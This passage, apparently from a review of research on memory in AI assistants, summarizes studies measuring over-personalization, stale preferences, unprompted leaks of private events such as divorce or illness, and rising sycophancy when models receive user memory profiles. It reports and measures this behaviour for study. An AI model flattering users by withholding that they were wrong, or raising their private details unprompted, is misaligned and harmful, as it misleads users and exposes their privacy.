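Six models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions without memory and with each of four memory systems. Memory lowered the average score by 26–61%. On unrelated questions, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38.0 and 77.6 with it. On questions containing a false fact, its score fell from 81.0 to between 37.8 and 44.4.

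The comparison favors the models without memory, because they have no personal details to misuse. To measure what memory contributes, Hu and colleagues also ran the same systems on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations. With GPT-4o mini, MemOS remembered best but was also among the worst for over-application. But plain search beat Mem0 on both tests, so systems that over-apply more don't always remember better.

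Adding prompts or other processing between retrieval and the reply improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but the methods with the largest gains often reduced LoCoMo scores, by up to 8.5%. Retrieval is part of the problem, because the memory systems returned entries even when none was very relevant to the question.

One reason may be how products present memories to the model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that products often insert memories as a flat list of facts and preferences. An entry such as "likes a playful tone" leaves out where the preference applies. Users can add the limits themselves, for instance with "use a casual tone with me, but not in anything I send to other people", but none of these studies tested whether that works.

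### Outdated and private information in newer systems

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers, at Meta and the University of Pennsylvania, built 200 artificial users from pooled records of real social media activity. The users' histories are about 400,000 tokens each and include interests that grow, fade or end.

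The systems did fairly well at answering general questions without unnecessary personal references (75–87%) and at not returning to the same preference in successive chat answers (81–98%). They had more trouble with outdated preferences. GPT-5.5 relied on an expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it worked from notes it had written about the user, and in 51.4% when Mem0 retrieved short facts for it. A retrieved fact about a cruise matches a travel question equally well before and after the trip.

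The test also included private events, such as a divorce or an illness, that the model should not bring up unprompted. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked such details in 36.6% of replies when it read the full history and in 6.5% when it read its own notes. Across the three tasks that most directly measure restraint, using notes instead of the full history raised Gemini's score from 57.0% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4% to 71.0%.

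Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to how each model treats the information in its notes. How the notes are written also seems to matter. When the two models exchanged notes, Gemini showed more restraint with GPT-5.5's notes than with its own, and GPT-5.5 showed less with Gemini's. The paper gives two different sizes for these changes but the same directions.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on users' preferences about how an assistant should help. Storing memories in files made models better at choosing the right preference and noticing when it had changed, but the models still applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

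### When a profile makes the model more agreeable

A stored profile can affect a reply even if it contains no preference about the question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as overly agreeable if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. A model classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

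The models answered without context, with a student's full chats, or with a short memory profile based on those chats:

| Model | Overly agreeable without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
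| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile may have had the larger effect because the researchers supplied it with a prompt to personalize the reply. They suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the models the same instruction with an empty profile would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction alone.

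Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length, with no personal details, raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, MIT EECS's account of the study for general readers, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

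Political explanations gave a different result. The students rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views, with and without their chats in the context. Overall, the chats made no significant difference for either of the two models tested in this part. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing.

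Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial products, which may build and use profiles differently. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, also shows that a profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

### Can a model judge recognize over-application?

Most of these results depend on model judges, and some judges have a harder task than others. In BenchPreS, people decided which preferences belonged in a message, and the judge only had to detect which ones appeared. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 89% of a sample. A judge that must also decide whether a preference belongs has much more room for error.

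*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this second task on 403 conversations, each with a good reply and a reply containing one planted error. The judge model read one reply at a time and decided whether it used the user's history correctly, too little or too much. Kimi K2.5 recognized 66.5% of the errors but also rejected 24.6% of the good replies. Qwen3 32B recognized 32.0% of the errors and rejected 2.5% of the good replies. The judges also mistook 26.6% of the replies that neglected a preference for over-application.

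On a sample of 100 conversations, two human annotators each recognized 94.4% of the replies that used too little of the user's history. They recognized only 62.5% and 50.0% of the replies that used too much of it (over-application), while Kimi K2.5 recognized 70.0%. Even careful readers evidently often accept uses of personal information that the test counts as excessive. The high rates of over-application in BenchPreS are therefore more convincing than those in tests that include borderline cases.

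Judges picked the good reply in 89.0% of cases when they saw both replies side by side, but gave it the higher score in only 63.0% when they scored each reply separately. Pairs for preference tuning may therefore be easier to label reliably than single replies, provided that one reply in each pair handles the preference correctly.
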